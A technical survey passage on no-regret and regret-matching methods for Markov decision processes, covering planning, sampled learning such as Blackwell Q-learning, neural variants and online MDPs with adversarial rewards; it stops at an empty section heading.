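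The theorem of Kash and colleagues concerns the average, but in the two-state example the average was less accurate than regret matching's latest table, Q₂₀, which is off by only 0.000006, the same as value iteration's. This happens in every MDP after enough sweeps.

If an action a has a Q⋆ in state s that is lower than the best one by Δ > 0, then as k grows, the average Q-value of a approaches Q⋆(s, a), and the learner's average payoff approaches the best Q⋆ in s. The average regret of a therefore approaches −Δ, so its accumulated regret eventually stays negative and regret matching assigns zero probability to a. Once this holds for every suboptimal action in every state, the learners play only optimal actions, and each further sweep multiplies the error by at most γ.

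In the example, this phase begins at sweep 6. In general, the starting sweep is unknown, and a small gap can delay the phase for a long time. The bound on the average limits the delay to order 1/Δ² sweeps.

### Tests and a variant that fails

Kash and colleagues tested six learners on a grid world in which the player has to walk around a cliff. Each move has a reward of −1, stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100, and the best route has a value of −13. They used no discounting, so the convergence theorem does not apply. The learners still found the optimal route and its Q-values, including those that may not satisfy the condition on absolute regret.

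Kash and colleagues also tested updating one state at a time. If a state s is updated only occasionally, its updates skip some rounds of the learner at a next state s′ and use others more than once, which full sweeps avoid. The no-regret bound applies to the average over all rounds at s′, which may differ from the average over the rounds used to update s. They prove that the average still converges with probability one if the planner picks the state to update uniformly at random, since each round at s′ is then used once on average in the updates of s. In the tests, they instead updated the states visited by a simulated player that had a 10% chance of taking a random action, and the method also converged.

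One of the six learners was their own variant, RM++, which adds only the positive part of each round's regrets to the record. Their proof that it is no-regret relies on a bound that cannot hold. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) shows this with an opponent who gives a payoff of 1 to whichever of two actions has the lower probability. That action then has a regret of at least ½ in every round, so after T rounds one of the two records is at least T/4 for any algorithm. The bound in the proof would keep both records from growing faster than √T.

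RM++ can also have large true regret. Suppose the first action gives a reward of 1 in four out of every five rounds and the second action gives a reward of 1 in the fifth. RM++ settles at playing the first action with probability about ⅔. At that probability, the first record grows by 0.8 × ⅓ per round and the second by 0.2 × ⅔, which keeps their ratio at two to one. The player's average reward is 0.6 per round, while always playing the first action would give 0.8. This weakness did not show up in the grid world because Q-values in an MDP with fixed rewards settle as the learners improve.

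### Learning from the policy's true Q-values

Each learner can also receive the true Q-values of the current policy πₜ. The planner then solves a system of linear equations in every round t to find the value of πₜ in all states, as in policy iteration. The payoff vectors no longer include values from older policies.

Write Vₜ(s) and Qₜ(s, a) for these true values. The advantage of an action is

Aₜ(s, a) = Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s),

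which is exactly the regret that the learner at s adds for action a in round t. A positive advantage means that the player would gain by taking a once and then returning to πₜ. The performance-difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002, relates such one-time gains to the gain from changing the whole policy. For any policies π and π′ and any starting state s₀,

V^π(s₀) − V^π′(s₀) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) · A^π′(s, a).

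d(s) is the discounted share of time that a player who follows π spends in state s. It equals (1−γ) times the sum over t of γᵗ·P(the player is in s at step t), and the shares of all states add up to 1.

The proof follows a player who uses π. At each step, the player takes an action a in state s, receives reward r and moves to s′. The advantage of a under π′ is the expected value of r + γ·V^π′(s′) − V^π′(s). When these advantages are multiplied by γᵗ and summed over all steps, the value terms of neighbouring steps cancel, leaving only −V^π′(s₀) from the first step. The expected sum is therefore the expected total discounted reward of π minus V^π′(s₀), which is the left-hand side of the lemma.

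In the two-state example, always staying gives A a value of 2, and going once has an advantage of 3 − 2 = 1. A player who goes is in A only at step 0, so the lemma gives a difference of 1, which matches the difference between the two policies' values, 3 − 2. In the other direction, staying has an advantage of 2.5 − 3 = −½ over the policy that goes. A player who always stays is in A at every step, so the lemma gives a discounted total of −½·(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = −1.

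### Experts in every state

In 2005, Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour used this idea to build an algorithm that runs a separate no-regret algorithm in each state, with the current policy's Q-values as payoffs. They designed it for rewards that change over time, but it also works for planning when the rewards are fixed.

Let π⋆ be an optimal deterministic policy and apply the lemma to π⋆ and πₜ:

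V⋆(s₀) − Vₜ(s₀) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d⋆(s) · Aₜ(s, π⋆(s)).

The weights d⋆(s) belong to the optimal policy, so they are the same in every round. Adding up over T rounds, the total at state s is the accumulated regret of the single action π⋆(s), which is at most the learner's total regret. Hence

average of V⋆(s₀) − Vₜ(s₀) over the T rounds ≤ ρ_T/(1−γ),

where ρ_T bounds the average regret. This argument needs only the upper bound on regret, and the number of states does not appear in the result. The fixed weights are essential. If the sum used the time that each πₜ spends in a state, the learners' regrets would get different weights in different rounds, and the no-regret guarantee would not apply.

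With regret matching or RM+, the newest policy is also the best so far. Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018), in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*, prove that both rules always choose a next distribution that does at least as well as the last one against the payoff vector they have just seen. If this holds in every state, then by the performance-difference lemma no state's value falls from one round to the next. The error of the last policy is then no larger than the average error, which gives

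V⋆(s₀) − V_T(s₀) ≤ √n / ((1−γ)²·√T).

Anagnostides and colleagues show that, for RM+, the gain in a state is at least the square of the best action's advantage, divided by the sum of the entries in the new record. For regret matching, they can guarantee this only if the best action's accumulated regret is not negative. Otherwise the learner may stall until that regret climbs back to zero. The √T bound still holds, because it depends only on the total regret.

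In the two-state example, choosing "stay" and "go" with equal probability gives A a value of 8/3. The Q-values are 7/3 for "stay" and 3 for "go", so the regrets are −⅓ and ⅓, and regret matching chooses "go" with probability 1 from the next round on. The Q-value of "go" already includes the full value of B, which took several sweeps to reach A in Blackwell value iteration.

### Natural policy gradient is Hedge in every state

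Policy gradient methods treat a policy as a set of adjustable numbers and change them in the direction that raises its value fastest. In the softmax form, each state and action has a number θ(s, a), and the player takes a with probability proportional to e^θ(s, a). The gradient with respect to θ(s, a) is

d(s)·πₜ(a | s)·Aₜ(s, a)/(1−γ),

with d(s) now the time that πₜ itself spends in s. If the current policy rarely visits a state or rarely takes an action, the gradient there is small, even when the advantage is large.

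The natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, divides out both factors. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. The update is then

πₜ₊₁(a | s) = πₜ(a | s) · e^(η·Aₜ(s, a)) / Zₜ(s),

where η is a step size and Zₜ(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Using Qₜ instead of Aₜ gives the same probabilities, since the two differ by the same constant for all actions in a state. This is exponential weights, or Hedge, in every state, with the true Q-values as payoffs. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that it is also a special case of the algorithm of Even-Dar and co-authors. The same multiplicative update appears in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), where later rewards count in full.

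Hedge's regret bound alone would give an error of order 1/√T. Agarwal and colleagues prove a rate of 1/T by also using the policy's improvement in every round. Their proof has three steps.

First, the update rule says that η·Aₜ(s, a) = ln(πₜ₊₁(a | s)/πₜ(a | s)) + ln Zₜ(s). Put this into the performance-difference lemma for π⋆ and πₜ. Let Kₜ(s) be the relative entropy between π⋆ and πₜ in state s, which for a deterministic π⋆ is −ln πₜ(π⋆(s) | s). Then

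V⋆(s₀) − Vₜ(s₀) = 1/((1−γ)η) · Σₛ d⋆(s) · [Kₜ(s) − Kₜ₊₁(s) + ln Zₜ(s)].

Second, the lemma for πₜ₊₁ and πₜ shows that ln Zₜ(s) is never negative and that

ln Zₜ(s) ≤ η·[Vₜ₊₁(s) − Vₜ(s)].

In an ordinary regret bound, the term ln Zₜ(s) comes from taking steps of a fixed size, and it can add to the bound in every round. Here each such addition comes with an equal rise in the policy's value. Because values cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), the total of these additions is bounded.

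Third, add up over T rounds. The K terms cancel between neighbouring rounds, which leaves at most ln n if the player starts with equal probabilities. The value terms also cancel, which leaves at most 1/(1−γ). Dividing by T gives

V⋆(s₀) − V_T(s₀) ≤ ln n/((1−γ)·η·T) + 1/((1−γ)²·T).

If η is at least (1−γ)·ln n, the error is at most 2/((1−γ)²·T) for any number of states and actions. For the ordinary softmax gradient, Agarwal and colleagues prove convergence but no rate.

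In later rounds the error falls geometrically. Once the Q-values are close to Q⋆, the weight of an action with gap Δ, relative to the best action, falls by a factor of about e^(ηΔ) each round. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an essentially sharp exponential rate for a fixed step size. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves geometric convergence for finite-horizon problems. In the two-state example with η = 1, the probability of "go" rises from 0.5 to 0.66, 0.78 and 0.86 in the first three updates, and the error in the value of A falls from 0.33 to 0.20, 0.12 and 0.07. After that, the error is multiplied by about e^(−½) ≈ 0.61 per update, because the gap between going and staying is ½.

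### Speed and assumptions compared with dynamic programming

The table compares the methods. The third column gives the number of rounds that guarantees an error of 0.01 when γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each state has two actions. For methods that produce a table of Q-values, the error is in those values, and for the others it is in the value of the policy. The last column gives the error in the two-state example after 20 rounds.

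| Method | Work per round | Rounds that guarantee 0.01 | Error after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | one sweep | 70 | 0.000006 |
| Policy iteration | solve for the policy's values | 70 | 0, from round 1 |
| Blackwell value iteration, average table | one sweep | about 160 million | 0.30 |
| Regret matching on true Q-values | solve for the policy's values | 200 million | 0, from round 1 |
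| Hedge on true Q-values | solve for the policy's values | 20,000 | 0.000015 with η = 1 |

All five methods need to know the transition probabilities and the rewards. Li and colleagues present Blackwell value iteration as an alternative to dynamic programming for MDPs, but it is no faster when the MDP is known and unchanging. If both methods start from a table of zeros and rewards are not negative, ordinary value iteration is at least as accurate in every entry after every sweep. This is because its tables rise steadily toward Q⋆, and the inequality Qₖ₊₁ ≤ F(Qₖ) keeps the learners' tables, and so their averages, at or below those of value iteration. Kash and colleagues say that their method does not improve on the standard algorithms for solving MDPs. They studied MDPs as a first step toward settings with several players, where standard single-player methods often do badly.

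As η grows, Hedge on true Q-values approaches policy iteration, which moves all the weight to the action with the largest Q-value at once. The bound of Agarwal and colleagues only improves with a larger η, so there is no reason to update gradually when the Q-values are exact. Gradual updates become useful when the Q-values are estimates.

A planner with too many states for a table can fit a function to the Q-values. If the largest error of the fit in any state is ε, the standard guarantee for approximate value and policy iteration allows a loss of order ε/(1−γ)², so one badly fitted state can weaken the whole guarantee. The performance-difference lemma instead weights each state by how often the optimal policy visits it. For no-regret learners on estimated Q-values, errors in states that the optimal policy never reaches therefore do not enter the bound on the average loss. Agarwal and colleagues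 derive guarantees of this kind for the natural policy gradient, in terms of average instead of worst-case errors. The bound for no-regret learners shrinks more slowly with the number of rounds T, at a rate of 1/((1−γ)√T) instead of the γ^T of dynamic programming.

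## Learning a Markov decision process from samples

Planning methods for Markov decision processes need the transition probabilities and the rewards. A player who doesn't know them has to learn by acting. In each step, the player takes an action a in state s, receives a reward R and lands in a state s′. The standard method, Q-learning, then moves one entry of its table toward a sampled version of the right-hand side of Bellman's equation:

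Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[R + γ·maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The step size α shrinks as the player gains experience, so that the noise in single samples averages out. SARSA replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action that the player takes next. Expected SARSA uses the average Q-value in s′ under the player's policy. Blackwell value iteration applies the Expected SARSA update to the whole table at once, using the true probabilities, which suggests trying the same with samples.

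### Two obstacles

Regret matching requires the result that each action in a state would have produced, but a sample shows the result of only one action. This is called bandit feedback, by analogy with a gambler who learns only what the chosen slot machine pays.

The second obstacle is that a player moving through an MDP visits some states far more often than others. The updates of s may then use only some of the rounds of the learner at s′, as in planning one state at a time. Suppose the learner at s′ earns 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even ones. If the player updates s only after odd rounds, the average that enters the table for s is 1, although the learner averages only ½ per round.

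### Weighting samples by their probability

Kash and colleagues address the first obstacle with importance weighting. If the player took action a with probability π(s, a), the new table entry for a is

[R + γ · Σₐ′ π(s′, a′)·Q(s′, a′)] / π(s, a),

and the entries of the other actions in s are set to 0. Each entry is correct on average, because the division exactly makes up for the rounds in which the player chose something else. But the entries are very noisy. An action with probability 0.01 and a payoff of 1 gets an entry of 100 about once in 100 visits and 0 the rest of the time. After 100 visits, there is a 37% chance that the player has never taken it and its average entry is still 0.

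Regret matching does not work with these weights because it gives some actions probability zero, and such an action would always get the entry 0, whatever it could earn. Kash and colleagues instead use a bandit algorithm such as Exp3 in each state. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) presents Exp3 as the version of Hedge for bandit feedback. Exp3 runs Hedge on importance-weighted payoffs, and its expected regret is of order √(nT ln n), compared with √(T ln n) for Hedge with full payoff vectors.

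For the second obstacle, Kash and colleagues keep the assumption from their planning result that each state to update is drawn uniformly at random. Under this assumption, the expected value of the average table converges to Q⋆. In a real MDP the next state depends on the action, and they call the assumption unreasonably strong.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for Q-learning. Q-learning's table converges with probability one if the player keeps trying every action in every state. If the true value is 1, an estimate that is 0 or 2 with equal probability has the correct mean in every round but is always off by 1. Kash and colleagues infer that their average table also converges in probability, but this doesn't follow without a separate bound on the spread of the estimates. Their experiments cover only the versions in which the player sees the payoffs of all actions.

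### Blackwell Q-learning

Li and colleagues avoid importance weights in a method they call Blackwell Q-learning. The player keeps a table Q and a policy π, and V(s) denotes the average of row s of the table under π(s). After taking action a in state s and landing in s′ with reward R, the player does the following:

1. Move Q(s, a) toward R + γ·V(s′) by a step of size α.
2. Move π(s) toward the action just taken by a step of size β. The probability of a rises, and the other probabilities in s shrink by the factor 1 − β.
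3. In s′, draw the next action with probability proportional to [Q(s′, a′) − V(s′)]⁺. If no entry is positive, any distribution will do.

For example, if π(s′) is (½, ¼, ¼) and the Q-values are (2, 3, 4), then V(s′) is 2.75. The differences are (−0.75, 0.25, 1.25), so the player draws the next action from (0, ⅙, ⅚).

Both step sizes shrink with experience, but β must shrink faster, so that β/α goes to zero. After k visits, the player could use α = 1/k^0.6 and β = 1/(k + 1), which are about 0.016 and 0.001 when k = 1,000. The table then has time to settle near the current policy's Q-values before the policy changes much.

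The first step needs no importance weight because the table keeps its old estimates for the actions that the player did not take, instead of setting them to zero. Uneven visits also do less harm here than to a no-regret learner. Each state-action pair has its own counter, so its step size shrinks only when the player tries that pair. For a fixed policy, the correct Q-values do not depend on how often the player visits each state, so uneven visits change how fast each entry converges but not its limit, as long as the player keeps trying every pair.

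### The convergence proof

Li and colleagues prove convergence using the framework from *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Differential Inclusions* (Perkins and Leslie, 2011). When the steps are small, the random updates nearly follow a smooth motion in continuous time, so it is enough to study that motion. For a fixed π, the table moves to the true Q-values of π, and the policy in each state moves toward the distribution ρ that step 3 computes from them.

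Let A(a) be the advantage of action a under π. The advantages average to zero under π, so the average advantage under ρ measures how much the player gains by moving toward ρ. It equals

Σₐ ρ(a)·A(a) = Σₐ ([A(a)]⁺)² / Σₐ [A(a)]⁺,

which is positive whenever some action has a positive advantage. By the performance-difference lemma, no state's value ever falls, and the values stop rising only when no action in any state has a positive advantage. At that point the policy satisfies Bellman's optimality equation. Li and colleagues use the total shortfall, Σₛ [V⋆(s) − V^π(s)], as a quantity that can only decrease.

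This is the policy-improvement argument behind policy iteration, a dynamic-programming method. It works for any rule that puts probability only on actions with positive advantages, and it uses neither the approachability theorem nor a regret bound. Perkins and Leslie had already used the argument for an almost identical method, in which the policy moves toward the action with the highest Q-value.

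A regret bound could not apply to Blackwell Q-learning in any case, because the algorithm doesn't record regret. Regret matching plays in proportion to accumulated regret, whereas step 3 uses only the advantages in the current table. Regret cannot be recovered from Q and π, although Li and colleagues argue that no history is needed because both are already averages. Suppose the payoff vectors are (1, 0) and then (0, 1), and the player takes the second action first and the first action second. The average payoff vector and the average distribution are both (½, ½), so neither action seems to have an advantage, but the player has earned nothing and has an average regret of ½ against each action.

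With two actions, the method is greedy because V(s) lies between the two Q-values, so only the action with the higher Q-value can have a positive advantage.

Li and colleagues' methods replace the maximum in Bellman's equation with an average, so they are different algorithms from value iteration and Q-learning, and the sampled version converges for reasons unrelated to approachability. Their results therefore do not support the claim in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) that value iteration and Q-learning follow as special cases of Blackwell's algorithm.

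### The cliff-walking test

Li and colleagues tested the method on the cliff-walking grid world that Kash and colleagues used in their planning tests. They ran 2,000 episodes, each a walk from the start to the goal, and averaged the results over 200 runs.

The other methods were Q-learning, SARSA and expected SARSA, all of which chose a random action in 10% of moves and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Li and colleagues also ran expected SARSA with 50% random moves, and it did worse than SARSA. By the end, Blackwell Q-learning and expected SARSA with 10% random moves had the best results, but expected SARSA reached them sooner.

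Li and colleagues conclude that their method has the advantage of no exploration setting to tune. They reason that regret matching keeps some probability on every action with positive regret. The player still has to choose the two sequences of step sizes, and the method may not explore enough without such a setting.

### An action that the player never tries

A player who takes only actions with positive estimated advantage can fail to learn the optimal policy. For example, suppose an MDP has a single state, γ = 0 and two actions, the first always paying 1 and the second always paying 2. The starting estimates are 1 and 0, and the starting policy is (½, ½). Then V is ½ and only the first action has a positive advantage, so the player takes it. It pays 1, so its estimate doesn't change. The policy moves toward the first action but never reaches it completely, so V stays between 0 and 1 and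 the first action remains the only one with a positive advantage. The player therefore never takes the second action or learns that it pays more.

The same happens for any γ below 1. The first estimate never falls below 1, because its target is 1 plus a non-negative term, and the second estimate stays at 0. The player can avoid this only if the step sizes happen to allow it. If the first policy step has size 1, the policy jumps to (1, 0), V equals the first estimate and no advantage is positive. If the player then picks an action at random, they may discover the second action.

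This example contradicts the theorem of Li and colleagues, which states that the policy converges to an optimal one with probability one. The framework of Perkins and Leslie requires the player to try every state-action pair in at least a fixed share of steps in the long run. Perkins and Leslie ensure this in their own method by giving every action a probability of at least ε. Li and colleagues use the framework without this minimum, although their rule gives probability zero to every action without a positive advantage. With ε = 0.05, the player in the example would try the second action after at most 20 steps on average. But ε is an exploration setting, and the player would have to keep taking the worse action in at least 5% of steps.

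This problem did not appear in the cliff-walking test, possibly because of the starting values in the Q-table. Li and colleagues do not report these values, but zero is a common choice. Every move has a reward of −1 or lower, so every true Q-value is also −1 or lower, and a table of zeros would be too optimistic everywhere. Once the player has tried one action in a state, that action's estimate and V are both negative. Every untried action has an estimate of 0, the highest in the state, so it gets a probability of at least ¼ on each visit. The player soon tries all four moves in every state that they keep visiting.

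In the one-state example, adding a constant to both rewards can change whether the player finds the better action. Suppose the table starts at (0, 0) and the player takes the first action first. If the rewards are 1 and 2, the table becomes (1, 0) and the player keeps taking the first action. If they are −2 and −1, the table becomes (−2, 0), and the player tries the second action next and correctly keeps taking it. The rewards in the two cases differ only by a constant of 3, which makes no difference to regret matching when the player sees the whole payoff vector.

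A player who knows an upper limit on the Q-values can start every estimate in the table at that limit, but this does not guarantee convergence when rewards are random. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 4 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 2. If the first sample replaces the starting estimate, as it does with α = 1/k^0.6, then with probability ½ the second action's estimate drops to 0 on its first try and the player never takes that action again.

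### Regret matching with neural networks

If a state is an image or a long game history, the player needs a function that generalises across states, usually a neural network. Jin, Keutzer and Levine (2017) adapted regret matching to this setting in *Regret Minimization for Partially Observable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, before Blackwell Q-learning existed. Their method, advantage-based regret minimisation (ARM), does accumulate regret. Like CFR+, on which it is modelled, it keeps a running total for every observation and action. These totals are sums of advantages, and ARM uses them as RM+ uses accumulated regrets. A table of totals would be too large, so two networks represent them. One estimates the value of an observation, and the other estimates Q-values with the positive part of the previous total added to its training targets. The difference between their outputs is the new total.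 In each round, the player collects a batch of experience with the current policy, trains both networks on it and computes the next policy.

Jin and colleagues compared ARM with deep Q-learning and with TRPO, a policy gradient method, on tasks where the player sees only part of the situation. On a navigation task in the game Doom, ARM generally learned faster than both and came close to the maximum score within a million simulator steps. In a sequence of five Minecraft levels, ARM and deep Q-learning could move up a level every 62,500 steps, while TRPO needed 93,750 to learn reliably. TRPO did best in a Doom corridor with monsters. When Jin and colleagues hid the centre of the screen in the corridor task, deep Q-learning did worse but ARM's performance hardly changed.

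These results are evidence that ARM works in practice, but CFR's regret bound does not cover it. The bound assumes exact tables and players with perfect recall, and ARM has neither. Jin and colleagues also replace the Q-value used in CFR with an ordinary one, which they consider acceptable when a player rarely sees the same observation twice in an episode.

Later methods differ mainly in how they estimate the accumulated regret. Deep CFR (2019) trains a network to approximate the table of regrets (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). In *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020), Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues store past policies instead of past data. They replay these policies to work out in hindsight how good earlier decisions were, and train a network to predict the resulting advantages. This avoids importance weights, whose variance is a serious problem in large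 environments.

*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) keeps importance weights and extends discounting and prediction to the neural setting. Its algorithm samples a single line of play and divides the payoff by the probability of sampling that line. On average, the training target at an information set is the true regret divided by the probability of reaching that set in the sample. This divisor is the same for every action at the set, so the targets within one iteration are in the correct proportions, and regret matching uses only those proportions.

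Regret matching is also awkward to train by gradient methods. Jin and colleagues considered a policy gradient version of ARM, but its formula contains the logarithm of the positive part of the total, which is undefined when that part is zero. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026), a method for games with several players, replaces regret matching with a softmax whose inputs include a network's prediction of the accumulated regret. As with exponential weights, every action then has a positive probability, although it can be very small. *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the policy gradient by training the policy network to match a target distribution computed from estimated advantages. Its updates are designed to keep regret low even if the estimates are biased.

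Regret matching may not improve on ordinary policy gradients once neural networks are involved. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared the two approaches in more than 7,000 training runs, using programs that compute exactly how much an ideal opponent could win against a given strategy in five large games. Methods based on CFR or fictitious play did not outperform generic policy gradient methods such as PPO. CFR was designed for games with hidden information, like these, so it is unlikely to compare any better in an MDP with a single player.

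## Changing rewards and adaptive opponents

No-regret learners have an advantage over dynamic programming in an MDP only when rewards can change from step to step, because there is then no single problem to solve in advance. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) analyses this case. The player knows the transition probabilities, which stay fixed. After each step the player sees that step's reward for every state and action, but knows nothing about later rewards. One of the paper's examples is a shop manager who can model demand and has to decide how much stock to order while prices and storage costs change.

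### Why planning once fails

Suppose there are two rooms, X and Y. In every step the player heads for one of them and reaches it with probability 0.9, or else ends up in the other. Room X gives a reward of 1 per step in the first 100 steps and nothing afterwards. Room Y gives nothing in the first 100 steps and 1 per step in the next 900. A player who solves the MDP with the first step's rewards always heads for X and collects a total of about 180. Always heading for Y would have given about 820.

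Replanning with the latest rewards after every step fails in the same way as follow the leader. If the reward alternates between the two rooms, replanning earns 0.1 per step, while always heading for the same room earns 0.5.

The benchmark is the best stationary policy in hindsight, scored by the rewards it would have collected along its own path. In the first example, this policy earns 820, while a player who changed rooms at the right moment would have earned about 900.

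### One learner per state, with changing rewards

Even-Dar and colleagues use the experts algorithm that also works for planning. It runs one no-regret learner per state, with the current policy's Q-values as payoffs. After step t, they compute the Q-values of the policy πₜ as if that step's rewards would last forever. There is no discounting, so a Q-value is the total by which rewards exceed the policy's long-run average.

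Write Jₜ(π) for the average reward per step that π would earn in the long run with the rewards of step t. The performance-difference lemma then becomes

Jₜ(π) − Jₜ(πₜ) = Σₛ d(s) · [Qₜ(s, π(s)) − Σₐ πₜ(a | s)·Qₜ(s, a)],

where d(s) is the long-run share of time that π spends in s. The bracket is the regret of the learner at s for not having taken π(s). As in planning, the weight d(s) is the same in every step, so the local regrets add up.

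However, Jₜ(πₜ) is what the player would earn after following πₜ for a long time. The real player's location still reflects earlier policies. The proof therefore needs two more conditions:

- The MDP forgets. If two players start in different states and follow the same policy, the difference between their state distributions shrinks by at least a factor of e^(−1/τ) per step. The number τ is the mixing time. In the two rooms the factor is 0.8, so τ is about 4.5.
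- The learners change slowly. In step t, no learner's distribution moves by more than √(ln n/t).

Under these conditions the average regret is of order τ²·√(ln n/T), and the number of states does not appear in the bound. If the player instead treated every deterministic policy as one expert, there would be n^S experts for S states, and the bound would grow with the square root of S. The constants are large, and for the two rooms the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.01 only after tens of millions of steps.

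Hedge changes its action probabilities slowly enough to meet the condition, but regret matching may not. If two actions give equal rewards for a million steps, regret matching splits evenly between them, and one step with unequal rewards then moves the player entirely to the better action. The condition would allow a change of about 0.0008. Regret matching still bounds the regret in terms of long-run average rewards, but this proof does not show that the player's actual rewards stay close to those averages.

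Sublinear regret requires some condition on the transitions. Suppose the player must go through one of two doors that lock behind them, and the opponent has secretly chosen, at random, the door behind which every step pays 1. Half the time the player picks the wrong door and never recovers. *Learning in Online MDPs* (2021) relaxes the mixing condition and gives an algorithm with regret of order √(T/α) for MDPs in which every state can be reached from every other, if play starts in each state with probability at least α.

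Kash and colleagues extended their analysis of local no-regret learning to changing rewards with fixed transitions. In this setting, the average Q-table stays close to the optimal Q-table for the average of the rewards so far. The result applies only to the table the player computes and doesn't cover the rewards the player earns while moving through the states.

The player can also avoid local learners by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward is linear in these shares, so the problem becomes a single online optimisation problem. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses this approach when transitions are fixed but unknown, and achieves regret that grows at the optimal rate in T and the number of actions.

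### Opponents who react

The guarantee of Even-Dar and colleagues assumes an oblivious opponent, one who fixes all reward functions in advance. In *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009) showed that this assumption is necessary. In their example, the player goes left or right from a central state and returns in the next step. When the player goes right, the opponent places a reward of 1 on the left, and when the player goes left, the opponent places it on the right. The player never gets a reward, but always going left or always going right would have given a positive average reward.

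Randomising does not protect the player here, because the reward comes one step after the action and the opponent sees the draw first.

For oblivious opponents, Yu and colleagues combine dynamic programming with Hannan's smoothing. They divide time into phases that slowly get longer. At the start of each phase, the player solves the MDP for the average of all rewards so far, adds small random numbers to the action values, and chooses the best action. The noise prevents the abrupt switches that make replanning without it fail. The average regret goes to zero with probability one. Its expected value falls at a rate close to T^(−1/4), slower than the T^(−1/2) of the experts algorithm, but the player solves the MDP only about 40,000 times in a million steps. A variant works when the player sees only the rewards on their own path.

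Ordinary regret can also be the wrong measure against an opponent who reacts. Suppose the opponent secretly picks one of two actions at random, and the player receives a reward of 1 in every later round if their first action matches it, and 0 otherwise. Both actions give the same reward from the second round on, so the player has almost no regret even after choosing wrongly. Policy regret instead compares the player's reward with what a fixed policy would have earned, including the opponent's reactions to that policy. Here it averages about T/2 over T rounds, whatever the player does. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (2021) proves that no algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive opponent. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) achieves policy regret of order √T by restricting how the opponent's responses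 may depend on the player's policies, but its algorithms have to search an exponentially large set of policies.

### When the transitions change too

When transitions change between rounds, low regret at each state no longer guarantees low overall regret. In an example from Kash and colleagues, a state s′ has two actions. The first pays 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, and the second does the reverse. A learner who splits evenly has no regret over all rounds, since either fixed action also averages ½. But if the transitions lead to s′ only in odd rounds, the learner earns ½ per visit where the first action would have earned 1. In the performance-difference lemma, the weight d(s′) changes from round to round, so a bound on the unweighted sum of regrets does not bound the weighted sum.

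Having the learner at s′ count only the odd rounds fails in larger problems. Suppose that from the starting state, action a leads to s′ in odd rounds and action b leads there in even rounds. A player who takes a needs a learner at s′ that counts the odd rounds, and a player who takes b needs one that counts the even rounds. With many states there can be exponentially many such plans. Counterfactual regret minimisation avoids this difficulty, even though an opponent who changes strategy also changes the transitions. Under perfect recall, only one sequence of the player's own actions leads to each decision point, so the same weights are correct for every plan that reaches it.

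A player who sees the transitions after each step can still run Hedge over whole policies. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, use a version that rarely changes its policy. If every possible transition function mixes with time τ, its regret against N policies is at most

(4 + 2τ²)·√(T ln N) + ln N.

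The regret grows slowly with N, but the computation is proportional to N. With two actions and 20 states, there are about a million deterministic policies, and the best stationary policy may have to randomise.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also prove that a general shortcut would solve the problem of learning parities with noise, so one is unlikely to exist. In each round of that problem, the player sees a string of bits and predicts a label. Apart from noise, the label records whether some unknown subset of positions contains an odd number of ones. The best known algorithm takes nearly exponential time, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that the problem is hard.

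The player's MDP can encode this problem as a network with one layer per bit and two columns, "even" and "odd". The player starts in "even" and moves down one layer at a time, and can switch columns only in layers whose bit is 1. A policy that tries to switch in exactly the layers of the unknown subset, and goes straight down where it cannot, ends in the column that matches the parity of the subset's bits. The last edge has loss 1 if the column disagrees with the label and 0 otherwise. Each path's total loss is therefore its prediction error on that example, so an efficient no-regret player would predict nearly as well as the best subset.

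The hardness requires an opponent who controls both the network and the costs. Efficient algorithms exist if either comes from a fixed distribution. They also exist if the opponent has only a few networks to choose from, with regret that grows in proportion to their number. For an opponent who can change the transitions only to a limited extent, *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) obtains regret of order √T plus a measure of how much the transitions change.

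Li and colleagues wrote that they saw no difficulty in extending their approachability method to changing rewards and transitions. The work on experts supports the extension to changing rewards, under the conditions that work assumes. A general extension to changing transitions that used one small learner per state would be efficient, so it would solve the parity problem.

### Learning against an opponent in a Markov game

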